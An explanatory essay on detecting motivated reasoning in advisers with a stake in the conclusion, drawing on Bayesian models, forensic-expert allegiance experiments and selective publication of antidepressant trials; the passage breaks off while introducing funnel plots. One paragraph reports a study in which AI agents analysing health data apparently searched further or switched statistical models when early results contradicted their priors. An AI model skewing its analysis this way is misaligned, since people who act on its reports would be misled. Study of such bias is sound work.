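# Detecting motivated reasoning in assessments by advisers with a stake in the conclusion

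## What motivated reasoning is and why one report rarely reveals it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish for a particular conclusion affects how someone seeks, weighs or presents evidence. Psychologists have argued about it for decades, mostly in relation to how ordinary people judge their own abilities, health and political party. It matters more in advisers, because other people act on what advisers conclude. Courts rely on forensic experts, regulators on drug companies' trials, presidents on intelligence analysts, and a growing number of people on AI systems. Many of these advisers have a stake in the answer, meaning anything that makes them better off or more comfortable if they reach one conclusion rather than another. The stake is most obviously money, but it can also be career, loyalty, a policy preference, or a preference that training has instilled in an AI model.

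*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review that remains the standard account, defines motivation as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task". This covers accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both affect which memories, beliefs and rules of inference the person uses. Someone who wants to believe they will do well academically may recall more past successes than failures, and develop a theory about why their personality suits them to study.

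Kunda argues that motivated reasoners reach the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they often give way to strong arguments on the other side. They don't realize that a different wish would have led them to different memories, and perhaps to an equally good case for the opposite view. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. So an adviser's sincerity is poor evidence that a report is undistorted, and a distorted report will usually look well argued because its author had to convince himself first.

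The illusion has exceptions. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that when a belief carries moral weight, people often know they are favouring it. In the experiments in *Bayesian or biased?*, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up with political beliefs closer to an unbiased benchmark. This gives little support to the idea that cleverer advisers go further wrong because they make better excuses.

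### What it is easily confused with

A motivated reasoner usually believes the report, unlike a liar, who knows that it misstates the evidence. An honest error, such as a consultant's misplaced decimal point, is as likely to hurt the client's case as to help it. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already thinks, can occur without a stake in the conclusion. A doctor who has settled on a grim diagnosis may overlook signs that the patient is fine, even while hoping to be wrong.

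Motivated reasoning is hardest to distinguish from an honest difference in priors, the probabilities people give a claim before seeing the evidence. Two engineers can read the same test results on a pump and disagree about its safety because one has watched twenty similar pumps fail. Each may suspect the other of bias even though neither is biased.

### How it shows on the page

Suppose a school district asks an adviser whether a new reading programme works, and the adviser helped to design it. The adviser's wish for a "yes" can bias the report through selective evidence, which means reporting the findings that favour a conclusion and leaving out the rest. For example, if eight schools tried the programme and scores rose in three, the report might describe only those three.

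Motivated reasoning can also enter through framing, when the choice of wording, comparison, definition or emphasis makes the same facts favour one conclusion. For example, a report may state that pupils on a programme gained six points over the year, but compare their scores only with their own scores from September and omit that pupils in schools without the programme also gained six points.

The body of a report may be fair even though its summary is more certain or more one-sided. For example, an adviser might write on page 40 that the results fit a small benefit but that the sample is too small to rule out no benefit, and then write on page 1 that "the programme improves reading".

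An evaluator who has only the report can catch the distorted summary by turning to page 40, and can notice the framing if they think to ask about the other schools. They can't tell from the report that five schools are missing.

### Two advisers with the same number

Even a complete and well-worded report may not show whether a motive shaped its conclusion. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2021) modelled a person who wants to be accurate but also wants a particular conclusion. Every such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone with no directional motive but a different prior, who holds identical beliefs after seeing any signal. "Bayesian" means updating by Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence.

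The mathematics is short. Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, a seminar draft, restates the theorem behind it. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that an unbiased person would give to possibility *i*, and *v*ᵢ the pleasure of believing in it. The biased person's probability is then proportional to *q*ᵢ × e^*v*ᵢ, scaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. With only two possibilities, true and false, the wish simply multiplies the odds by a fixed number. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds too, by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. So:

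reported odds = prior odds × factor for the wish × likelihood ratio

A product doesn't show where its factors came from. Suppose adviser A has no stake, and A's experience puts the odds of the claim at 4 to 1. Adviser B's experience puts them at even, but B has a wish that multiplies the odds by 4. Both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Later, both see a second piece of evidence that points the other way, with a likelihood ratio of 1/8.

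| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds from experience | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Factor for the wish | 1 | 4 |
| Odds stated before any evidence | 4 to 1 (80%) | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| After the first evidence (× 2) | 8 to 1 (89%) | 8 to 1 (89%) |
| After the second evidence (× 1/8) | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |

Without the wish, B would have reported 2 to 1 after the first piece of evidence, or 67%. The wish adds 22 percentage points, and nothing B says reveals it. Asking B for a prior in advance doesn't help, because the wish already affects that prior. Watching how B responds to bad news doesn't help either, because B retreats exactly as far as A does. Advisers who point out that they changed their minds when the facts changed have shown something useful, but a wish may still be influencing their conclusions.

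Little points out that finding an innocent Bayesian explanation for an adviser's conclusions does not clear the adviser either, because such an explanation always exists.

This holds only if B's wish acts once, as a fixed factor. If it acted on each piece of evidence, two pieces with a likelihood ratio of 2 would take B to 64 to 1 and A only to 16 to 1. An observer who knew that the true ratio was 2 could then tell that B was overreacting. But outside a laboratory the observer doesn't know the true ratio, and B would look like someone who honestly thought the evidence four times stronger than A did.

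Little's earlier model, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), suggests where an evaluator might look instead. In the model, a person chooses one conclusion by trading off how plausible it is against how pleasant it is. In the simplest version, where uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chosen conclusion differs from the unbiased one by the marginal pull of the wish multiplied by the variance of the unbiased belief. A wish therefore distorts the conclusion most when evidence is thin. The distortion also spreads to beliefs the person has no feelings about. A reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper report that she abused her office may decide that the newspaper is biased, purely because that keeps the good opinion of her plausible. The equivalent in an adviser's report is a harsh verdict on the reliability of an inconvenient source.

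### The trouble with the usual experiments

Psychologists ran into this problem long before Little formalised it. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the whole experimental literature without motives, arguing that people drew flattering conclusions because these fitted what they already believed. Some theorists decided that no experiment could settle whether motives played a part.

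In a common type of experiment on political bias, supporters of two parties read the same study, with its result favouring one side or the other, and rate how well the researchers did it. Each group rates the study more highly when the result favours its own side. This difference may not be bias, because a person should doubt a study more when it contradicts something they have good reason to believe. Suppose half of all studies are sound and always right, while the other half are no more reliable than a coin flip. A study now reports that some claim is false. A reader who thought the claim 90% likely to be true should put the chance that the study is sound at 17% (0.05 out of 0.30). A reader who thought it 10% likely should put that chance at 64% (0.45 out of 0.70). The two readers disagree sharply about the study's quality, even though both apply Bayes' rule correctly and neither cares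 whether the claim is true.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made this criticism in a 2020 article on the standard designs. Party loyalty is correlated with prior beliefs, so an experiment that varies whether information suits a person's party also varies whether it suits what the person already thought. Druckman and McGrath argued similarly in 2019 that the evidence offered for motivated reasoning about climate change fits equally well with people who want the truth but trust different sources. They concluded that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) cites both articles against the claim that partisans inevitably reason this way.

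Researchers have since found ways around this difficulty, all of which require controlling what the reasoner sees or wants. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people for an estimate they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, then sent them a message saying the truth was higher or lower. The messages were designed to give a Bayesian no clue about whether their source was honest, but people still tended to trust those that moved them in the direction they liked.

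*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) used more natural material and relied on the fact that the order in which a Bayesian learns things should not affect their final belief. In the first study, people read arguments about ballot propositions and learned which party's politicians backed them, either before or after reading the arguments. The order made no detectable difference. In the second study, each person had to argue for or against a proposition, with the side assigned at random. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for the proposition, and the gap was nearly 12% when people knew their side from the start.

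That contrast should worry anyone who commissions advice. The participants came from online samples, so Little and Nunnari present the extension to professionals as a conjecture. But an expert who knows which side is paying, or an analyst who knows which policy the minister has announced, resembles the participants who knew their side before they read the file.

Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, found the same ambiguity in AI systems that analyse data on their own. Yang gave them synthetic health records that were identical except that the suspected cause of throat cancer was labelled as a COVID-19 vaccine, an unnamed exposure or alcohol. The systems found harm most often when the label was alcohol, which they had rated beforehand as the most likely cause. A good Bayesian might do the same, so Yang looked for motivated reasoning in the steps of the analysis,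 checking whether the systems searched more when early results went against their prior or changed their choice of statistical model depending on the results. Yang calls that evidence suggestive, and clearest in the medical task. Nobody had given these systems a stake in the conclusion, so their behaviour is closer to confirmation bias than to reasoning driven by an adviser's wish for a particular conclusion.

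### What an evaluator can ask

People who accuse an adviser of bias tend to confuse three questions: whether the conclusion is wrong, whether the report is distorted, and whether the adviser's stake caused the distortion. Almost any combination of answers is possible. The reading programme may work even though its designer hid five schools. An honest, careful report may reach a false conclusion because the evidence was misleading. And a report may be distorted because it leaves out five schools whose results arrived late, in which case the adviser's stake didn't cause the distortion.

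The questions also require different information. The facts that show whether the conclusion is wrong may emerge years later or never. To judge whether the report is distorted, an evaluator needs a full-record comparison, which checks the report against all the evidence its author had, including what the author left out. To judge whether the stake caused the distortion, the evaluator needs some idea of what the adviser would have written without the stake. The cleanest way to get that is a counterfactual test, in which people assess the same evidence with only the stake changed. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree on the need to manipulate the motive itself, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly in the study of partisanship. In the two-adviser example, removing B's wish would lower B's figure from 89% to 67% and leave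 A's unchanged.

Pointing out that an adviser has a stake answers none of these questions. The stake does affect how much a report should change its reader's view, and likelihood ratios show by how much. Suppose an adviser with no stake endorses 90% of the programmes that work and 15% of those that don't. An endorsement from that adviser multiplies the odds that a programme works by 6. If an adviser with a stake endorses 90% of the good programmes and 60% of the bad ones, an endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the adviser endorses everything, it multiplies them by 1, which leaves them unchanged. A stake can therefore make an endorsement worthless as evidence, but it can't turn the endorsement into evidence against the programme. A weak case from someone with every reason to make a strong one may count against the programme, but that is because the case is weak. People with stakes also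 often know the most. The designer of the reading programme has probably spent more time in those eight classrooms than anyone else.

An evaluator who misses a distortion lets a bad programme into every school in the district and teaches the adviser that nobody checks. A false accusation throws away a sound conclusion and damages an honest person. It also makes it easier for people to attack findings they dislike, since almost every adviser has some stake that an opponent can name. When distortion is uncommon, a larger share of accusations will be false. Suppose a stake has distorted 20 reports in 100, and a test catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. It flags 16 distorted reports and 16 sound ones. A flagged report then has an even chance of being distorted, which is enough to justify asking for the full record but not enough to dismiss the adviser.

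US intelligence agencies have rules meant to guard against this kind of distortion, and particularly against politicization, in which officials, managers or the analysts themselves bend analysis to support or oppose a policy. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets out these rules, usually called the analytic standards. The 2015 version requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider alternatives. They must also show why the analysis matters to its reader, argue clearly, explain any change from earlier judgments, aim for accuracy, and use graphics where these help. A fixed vocabulary ties words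 to probabilities, so that "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" 80 to 95%. Most of these requirements address distortion in the report itself, and how consistently reviewers can apply them is open to dispute. They are much less effective against wishful thinking in an adviser's prior. For example, Advisers A and B would both write "very likely" for their 89%, and both could meet all nine tradecraft standards.

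## Forensic experts told which side had hired them

Advisers A and B both report 89%, but their reports differ once the stake is reversed. Suppose they now work for someone who wants the claim to be false. A doesn't wish for either answer, so A still reports 89%. B's wish now divides the odds by 4 instead of multiplying them by 4. With prior odds of 1 to 1 and a likelihood ratio of 2, B's odds become 1 to 2, so B reports 33%.

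| | Stake favours "true" | No stake | Stake favours "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Adviser B | 89% | 67% | 33% |

An evaluator can also work out the size of B's wish from the two answers, provided the wish shifts B's odds by the same factor in both directions. Odds of 8 to 1 and 1 to 2 differ by a factor of 16, so the wish multiplies or divides B's odds by 4, and B's honest odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. The evaluator doesn't need to know B's prior or whether the claim is true. If B's stake had stayed the same, the evaluator couldn't have told the wish from a different prior.

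B can't read the same file twice as if for the first time, so researchers studying human advisers have to give the file to many people, assign the stake at random and compare the groups. A tester can start an AI system afresh for each version of the question.

### Why court cases couldn't settle it

Sexually violent predator laws in many US states let the state confine offenders after their prison sentences end if experts judge them likely to reoffend. Each side usually brings its own psychologist, and the two often score the same offender on the same instruments. Each psychologist's scores tend to favour the side that hired them. In real cases, state experts reported much higher scores on a measure of psychopathy than defence experts did, as Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012) recount in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* Researchers call this pull towards the hiring side "adversarial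 allegiance".

A gap like that can appear without any expert changing their mind. Suppose ten psychologists would give an offender scores ranging from 16 to 34. If the defence lawyer hires the most lenient of them and the prosecutor hires the harshest, the court hears two honest opinions 18 points apart. Lawyers may also commission several opinions and call only the expert whose findings help their case.

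Some experts also choose which side they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose death penalty cases they would accept. Most (68%) would work for either side or the court, 20% would refuse everyone, and 9% would refuse only the prosecution. Nobody would refuse only the defence. Those who would refuse only the prosecution averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, against 3.3 for those who would work for anyone. That group had only 18 people, but the result suggests that attitudes differ between the two sides' experts before any lawyer contacts them.

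Court records mix the selection of experts who already lean toward a side with allegiance, in which experts shift after a side has hired them. Random assignment separates the two by spreading naturally harsh and lenient scorers roughly evenly across both sides. If the two sides' scores still differ by more than chance would explain, something after the assignment must have caused the difference.

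### The experiment

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran that experiment on working professionals, using an elaborate deception. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two risk instruments. In return, the experts agreed to come back a few weeks later and score offender files, at $100 a file, for what they thought was a real legal consultation.

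When they returned, each expert spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, he was a retired attorney turned professor, who told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He told the experts on the defence side that not every sex offender poses a high risk of reoffending. He told those on the prosecution side that the offenders his unit brought to trial were a select group, more likely than others to reoffend. He hinted to both sides that there would be more work to come.

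Everyone then scored the same cases. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes files containing real court, police and prison records, earlier psychological evaluations, and an interview transcript that the researchers had invented from the offenders' histories. The researchers used three main cases and added a fourth with very low psychopathy to see whether the effect would shrink when scores had little room to fall, which it did to some extent.

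The researchers trained 118 people and paid the 108 who returned, which is the number of participants usually cited. According to a blog account, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013), four of the 108 guessed that the consultation was fake, and the researchers discarded their data. That leaves at most 104 to analyse, while a conference abstract by Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, reports 100 deceived experts. With about 50 people on each side, the discrepancy makes little difference to the result.

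Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence, with effect sizes (*d*) of up to 0.85. *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. If scores follow a bell curve, the largest effect, 0.85, means that the average prosecution expert scores the offender higher than about 80% of defence experts do, and that a randomly chosen prosecution expert gives a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. Both figures would be 50% if there were no effect.

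On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which is scored out of 40, the prosecution's experts gave scores averaging about three points higher than the defence's in each of the three main cases. Evaluators commonly treat 30 as the threshold for considering someone dangerous, so a few points can change how a court sees a person. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, to imitate a trial. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher, although ordinary measurement error should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%.

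That last comparison somewhat overstates the effect of allegiance. The 3% figure assumes that experts disagree only as much as the instrument's published error allows, but these experts disagreed far more than that, even when they worked for the same side. If scores follow a bell curve, an average gap of three points with 29% of pairs more than six points apart implies a standard deviation of about 3.8 on each side. With that much spread, about 13% of pairs would show such a gap in the prosecution's favour even if allegiance had no effect. On this rough calculation, allegiance still doubled the rate of large one-sided disagreements.

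### Where the scores moved

The effect was weaker on the other instrument, the Static-99R, where the difference between the sides reached statistical significance in only one of the four cases. The Static-99R is an actuarial tool that estimates risk from a fixed set of facts about the offender and leaves less to the evaluator's judgment. With the PCL-R, the evaluator has to decide such things as whether a man is "glib" or "superficially charming", and two people can read the same transcript and disagree in good faith.

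An evaluator with limited time should therefore start with the parts of a report that depend most on judgement. In the reading programme report, the average test scores are probably right, but the claim that three schools "implemented the programme fully" and five did not deserves much more attention, because the adviser decided what "fully" meant and could see the results while deciding.

Advisers who agree on a number can still be biased in how they describe it. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a study in which Chevalier and colleagues surveyed 109 experts about how they report the Static-99R. A score means little until it is compared with a reference group. Experts who usually worked for the prosecution were far more likely to favour comparison with high-risk offenders, a form of framing that makes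 the same score look more alarming. But the survey didn't assign experts to a side, so selection could explain some of the difference.

### How clean was the test?

Murrie and colleagues came close to changing only the stake. Both sides paid the same, so the fee can't explain the difference between them. That leaves loyalty to a team and the hope of future work from it. But the lawyer's remarks also differed, and one contained information. If a prosecutor says that his unit tries only the worst offenders, an expert who believes him has some reason to expect a worse offender. An ambiguous answer in the transcript might then look more like glibness, even if the expert has no preference about the conclusion.

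The experiment therefore establishes that the hiring side affected the scores, but it is less conclusive about whether the psychologists' wish for a particular result did. Trust in the lawyer or an ordinary search for confirming evidence could have contributed. A judge may not care much which explanation is right, since in each case the defendant's score depends on who hired the psychologist. The cause matters more to someone choosing a remedy, because withholding the lawyer's theory of the case from the expert would help with misplaced trust but do less about loyalty.

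There was also no neutral group. The three-point gap could mean that prosecution experts went up, that defence experts came down, or both.

Murrie and colleagues argue that the pull toward the hiring side is probably stronger in real cases, because experts choose whom to interview and which further sources to consult, and spend weeks with the lawyers who hire them. That seems likely, but nobody cross-examined the participants about their scores, and the prospect of a hostile lawyer going through each item may restrain some experts in court.

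### Which expert was biased?

Even with all the data, nobody can say whether a particular expert shaded a score to suit the side that had hired them. In one case, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and defence experts from about 17 to 34. The lowest score came from someone who believed they were working for the prosecution. A defence expert who gave 17 might have been shading the score, or might have been a lenient scorer who would have given 17 whichever side had hired them.

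Each expert has two possible scores for a file, one for each side, and the researchers can observe only one of them. Random assignment lets them estimate the average difference between the two scores across the group, but not the difference for any one expert. An average shift of three points could mean that every expert's score shifted by three, or that half shifted by six and the rest not at all.

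Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, that not every expert showed biased scoring. That is probably true, but the study's design doesn't let us count or identify the unbiased ones. The researchers looked for traits that would predict which experts would be biased and found none. Experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders made no difference, and a handful of extreme scorers didn't account for the effect.

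To test one person for this bias, an evaluator would need that person to score many comparable files, with the side assigned at random each time. A forensic agency could conceivably do this with its regular experts, but a minister reading a single report can't. The group result does give the minister a reason to expect a shift of a certain size from people in that position, and so to discount the report somewhat or ask for a second opinion from someone the other side has hired.

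### "Almost nobody thought that it was their problem"

The experts were no help in finding the bias. Murrie told Childress (2013), in *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*, that participants saw allegiance as a problem in their field, but "almost nobody thought that it was their problem". State employees suspected private practitioners, and older and newer experts blamed each other. The researchers sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with others, but this changed few minds.

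Murrie once felt the same. In UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, he recalls that for years he said, "We really are unbiased, because we're required to be", until he noticed the profession had no data on the question.

The participants had no way of checking whether the side that hired them had affected their scores. An expert who gave a file 27 for the prosecution can't tell by introspection that she would have given it 24 for the defence. Some of those who claimed to be immune may have been right. But in surveys reviewed in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators recommended willpower and introspection as cures for bias, and neither can reveal the score an evaluator would have given for the other side. Even an honest adviser's assurance that the client had no influence is therefore very weak evidence.

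### Later experiments

Later studies have often found allegiance, but not always or on every measure. McAuliff and Arter (2016) randomly assigned 100 experts on witness suggestibility to the prosecution or the defence and gave them a police interview with a five-year-old girl. When the interview was badly suggestive, experts on both sides planned to talk mostly about its faults. When it was reasonably sound, the prosecution's experts planned to focus on its strengths, while the defence's experts still focused on its faults. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes the study, but its headline reverses this result. The side experts were assigned to didn't significantly affect how they rated the interview or the child's accuracy.

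Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar split in Germany. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous child abuse case for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. Ratings of the allegation's credibility didn't differ significantly. But when participants listed the evidence they found most compelling, those working for the defence picked more items against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyers, a gap of 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1.

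Neither part of that result is strong. The difference in evidence was barely significant (*p* = 0.047), the difference in ratings fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.060), and the sample was smaller than the 206 people planned. Otzipka and Volbert also report that only one of two earlier teams using the same case materials and hiring letters produced an allegiance effect. Still, in both this study and McAuliff and Arter's, the effect of the stake was clearer in the evidence people chose to stress than in their verdicts. An evaluator who compares only the conclusions of two reports could miss it.

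The obvious remedies have done poorly. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants used the "analysis of competing hypotheses", a method devised for intelligence analysts. Its users mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation, then favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference. *Testing the waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021) examined "hot tubbing", in which opposing experts testify together. Experts who initially favoured one side showed allegiance whether they testified together or separately, and the bias didn't fade as the case went on.

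### Testing for a wish without changing it

Experimenters often cannot reassign a person's stake in the conclusion. They cannot, for example, turn a lifelong Democrat into a Republican. Thaler's design in *The Fake News Effect* leaves what people want to believe unchanged and removes the information instead.

Suppose someone thinks a crime figure is equally likely to be above or below 50. A source that either always tells the truth or always lies tells them it is above 50, and they have to judge which kind of source is more likely. Given their belief about the figure, a truthful source and a lying one each had a one-in-two chance of sending this message. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a Bayesian shouldn't change how much they trust the source, whatever their prior about it.

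The roughly 1,000 American participants thought messages that suited their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with trust in messages on neutral topics falling in between. The effect appeared on eight of the nine political topics and again in a preregistered replication a year later. People even trusted false messages that reinforced their errors more than true ones that corrected them.

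An organisation could put questions like these to its own analysts if it knows the numerical answers and they don't. The result would again be more reliable for a group than for one person answering ten questions. Adviser B would pass, because B's starting estimate already includes the wish and B then treats the message as an unbiased person would. Thaler's test detects only wishes that affect how people handle new information, so detecting B's bias requires changing who B works for.

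## Antidepressant trials and the evidence left out of print

Drug companies want their drugs to work, and researchers can't vary that stake experimentally. But an evaluator can sometimes examine all the evidence an adviser had, and American drug trials make this possible. Before a company begins a trial that it means to use in an application to sell a drug, it must register the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, and state what it will measure and how it will analyse the results. Afterwards it must report those results and hand over the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check the company's analysis. Doctors mostly read about the drug in medical journals, where many of the trials that the FDA has seen never appear.

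In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the full record of trials with the published record for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. They took the FDA's verdict on each of 74 trials, which had enrolled 12,564 patients in total, and looked for a journal article on the same trial, matching by details such as drug, dose, sample size and lead investigator. When they found no article, they contacted the company, and finally sent it a certified letter with a deadline for saying whether the results had been published.

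| FDA's verdict | Trials | In print, agreeing with the FDA | In print as positive, against the FDA's verdict | Not in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A trial counted as questionable if, for example, its main measure did not show a significant benefit but several secondary measures did. A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently successful. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) successful.

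All 11 trials in the fourth column failed on the measure the company had named in advance. Each article presented some other, positive result as if it were the main one. Two articles gave the failed result less prominence, and nine left it out.

Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, using Hedges's *g*, which is the *d* used in the experiment on forensic experts, with a small correction for sample size. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journal articles, which is 32% higher. The increase ranged from 11% for controlled-release paroxetine to 69% for nefazodone. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.31 means that a random patient on the drug does better than a random patient on placebo 59% of the time. With an effect of 0.41, the figure is 61%. The increase is large as a percentage mainly because the benefit is small.

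Leaving out unpublished trials explains a little over half of the inflation. In the FDA's data, the average effect was 0.37 in published trials and 0.15 in unpublished ones. Dropping the unpublished trials raises the overall average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the articles reported the remaining trials raises it to 0.41. Every fluoxetine trial was published, but the drug's effect was still larger in the journals (0.29) than in the FDA's data (0.26).

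### What the comparison leaves open

The published record was badly distorted, but it was right that the drugs work. Each of the 12 drugs beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials. A doctor who believed the journals would have overestimated the benefit.

The comparison also can't establish that the companies' stake caused the distortion. Companies may have withheld bad results, or journal editors may have rejected failed trials as uninteresting. Turner and colleagues say that they can't tell which. All the trials had industry sponsors, so there is no disinterested group to compare them with. Editors' preferences can't fully explain the distortion, though, because rejecting failed trials doesn't produce articles that give a failed trial a new main result. Authors may have made that change to please editors, their employers, or both.

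A company might reply that some trials had flaws and didn't deserve publication. Turner and colleagues answer that well-funded companies ran these trials to international guidelines, and that the companies owe the patients who took part a public explanation for not publishing the results. The analysis also depends on Turner and colleagues' own judgement. They describe the 11 articles as conveying success "in our opinion", and because they excluded articles covering several trials at once, they probably counted as unpublished a few trials that had technically been published. Turner disclosed that he had once worked for the FDA as a medical reviewer.

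### Three favourable studies out of ten

Leaving out studies can reverse a conclusion even when everything in the report is true. Suppose a study comes out favourable with probability 0.6 if a drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6/0.3, or 2, for a favourable study and 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, for an unfavourable one.

Suppose a study has a 60% chance of a favourable result if a drug works and a 30% chance if it doesn't. An adviser has ten studies, three favourable and seven unfavourable, but reports only the favourable ones. A reader who assumes there were no others multiplies the odds that the drug works by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The likelihood ratio for all ten studies is 2³ × (0.4/0.7)⁷, or about 0.16. If the reader began with even odds, she would conclude from the report that the drug has an 89% chance of working, compared with 14% if she had seen the full record.

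She can do better if she knows that the seven studies exist, even without seeing them. Suppose she knows that there were ten studies and that this adviser would report three favourable ones whenever he had at least three. Then she can infer from his report only that at least three of the ten were favourable. That would happen 99% of the time if the drug works and 62% of the time if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.6. If she knows instead that he always reports every favourable study, she can work out that the other seven were unfavourable.

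| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the drug works, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three favourable studies, apparently the only ones | 8 | 89% |
| Ten studies exist, and the adviser shows three good ones if he can | 1.6 | 62% |
| Ten studies exist, and the other seven were unfavourable | 0.16 | 14% |

The same three studies appear in every row. How much they show depends on how many other studies there were and how the adviser chose among them, and a report written to persuade rarely includes either. Four hidden failures would cancel the three successes, because they would lower the ratio to 0.85.

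In the example, studies are independent, equally informative, and either favourable or unfavourable. Real trials of useless drugs rarely give favourable results, which changes the calculation considerably, as one of the newer antidepressants shows.

### The newer drugs

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, in a follow-up that reuses the title *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. The comparison covered 30 trials with 13,747 patients. The FDA judged 15 trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, 7 were published and reported as not positive. For the older drugs, the equivalent figure was 3 out of 36 in the original paper and 4 out of 37 in the follow-up.

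Of the remaining eight failed trials, six were never published, and two appeared only in a joint article that announced a positive result. As a result, 17 of the 24 published trials looked successful, or 71%, compared with the FDA's 50%. The average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so the inflation was about half what it had been.

All eight trials tested one of two drugs, desvenlafaxine or vilazodone. Vilazodone had seven trials, of which two succeeded and five failed. Only the two successes appeared in journals, so a doctor searching the literature would have found a drug that worked in every trial. A review article that used the FDA's files called the five unpublished trials "astonishingly unfavorable".

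The FDA knew about all seven trials and still approved vilazodone, which can be reasonable. Suppose a useful antidepressant beats placebo in half its trials, roughly as the FDA's records suggest, while a useless one does so by luck in one trial out of 40, as the usual threshold for statistical significance implies. Each success has a likelihood ratio of 20 and each failure one of about 0.51. The two successes alone multiply the odds that the drug is useful by 400, while all seven trials multiply them by about 14. The full record still favours the drug, but the published record makes the evidence for it look nearly thirty times stronger than it is.

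Vilazodone's manufacturer could also say that the missing trials mostly tested doses that doctors don't prescribe. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved in their follow-up, the inflation across the four drugs disappeared, with an effect of 0.33 in both sets of data. But the FDA approves doses partly based on how well they did in trials, so restricting the comparison to approved doses removes many of the failures from the FDA data as well. This makes the result less reassuring than it looks.

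The improvement seems real, although four drugs are a small sample. Between the approvals of the two groups of drugs, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register trials publicly and called for a public database of results. The 2022 paper attributes much of the improvement to these rules but acknowledges that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had the same effect. Enforcement was weak, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

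### Could a careful reader of the journals have known?

Researchers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its size. Small studies scatter widely around the true effect and large ones cluster near it, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with poor results are missing, the funnel has a gap on one side, and small studies seem to show stronger effects than large ones.

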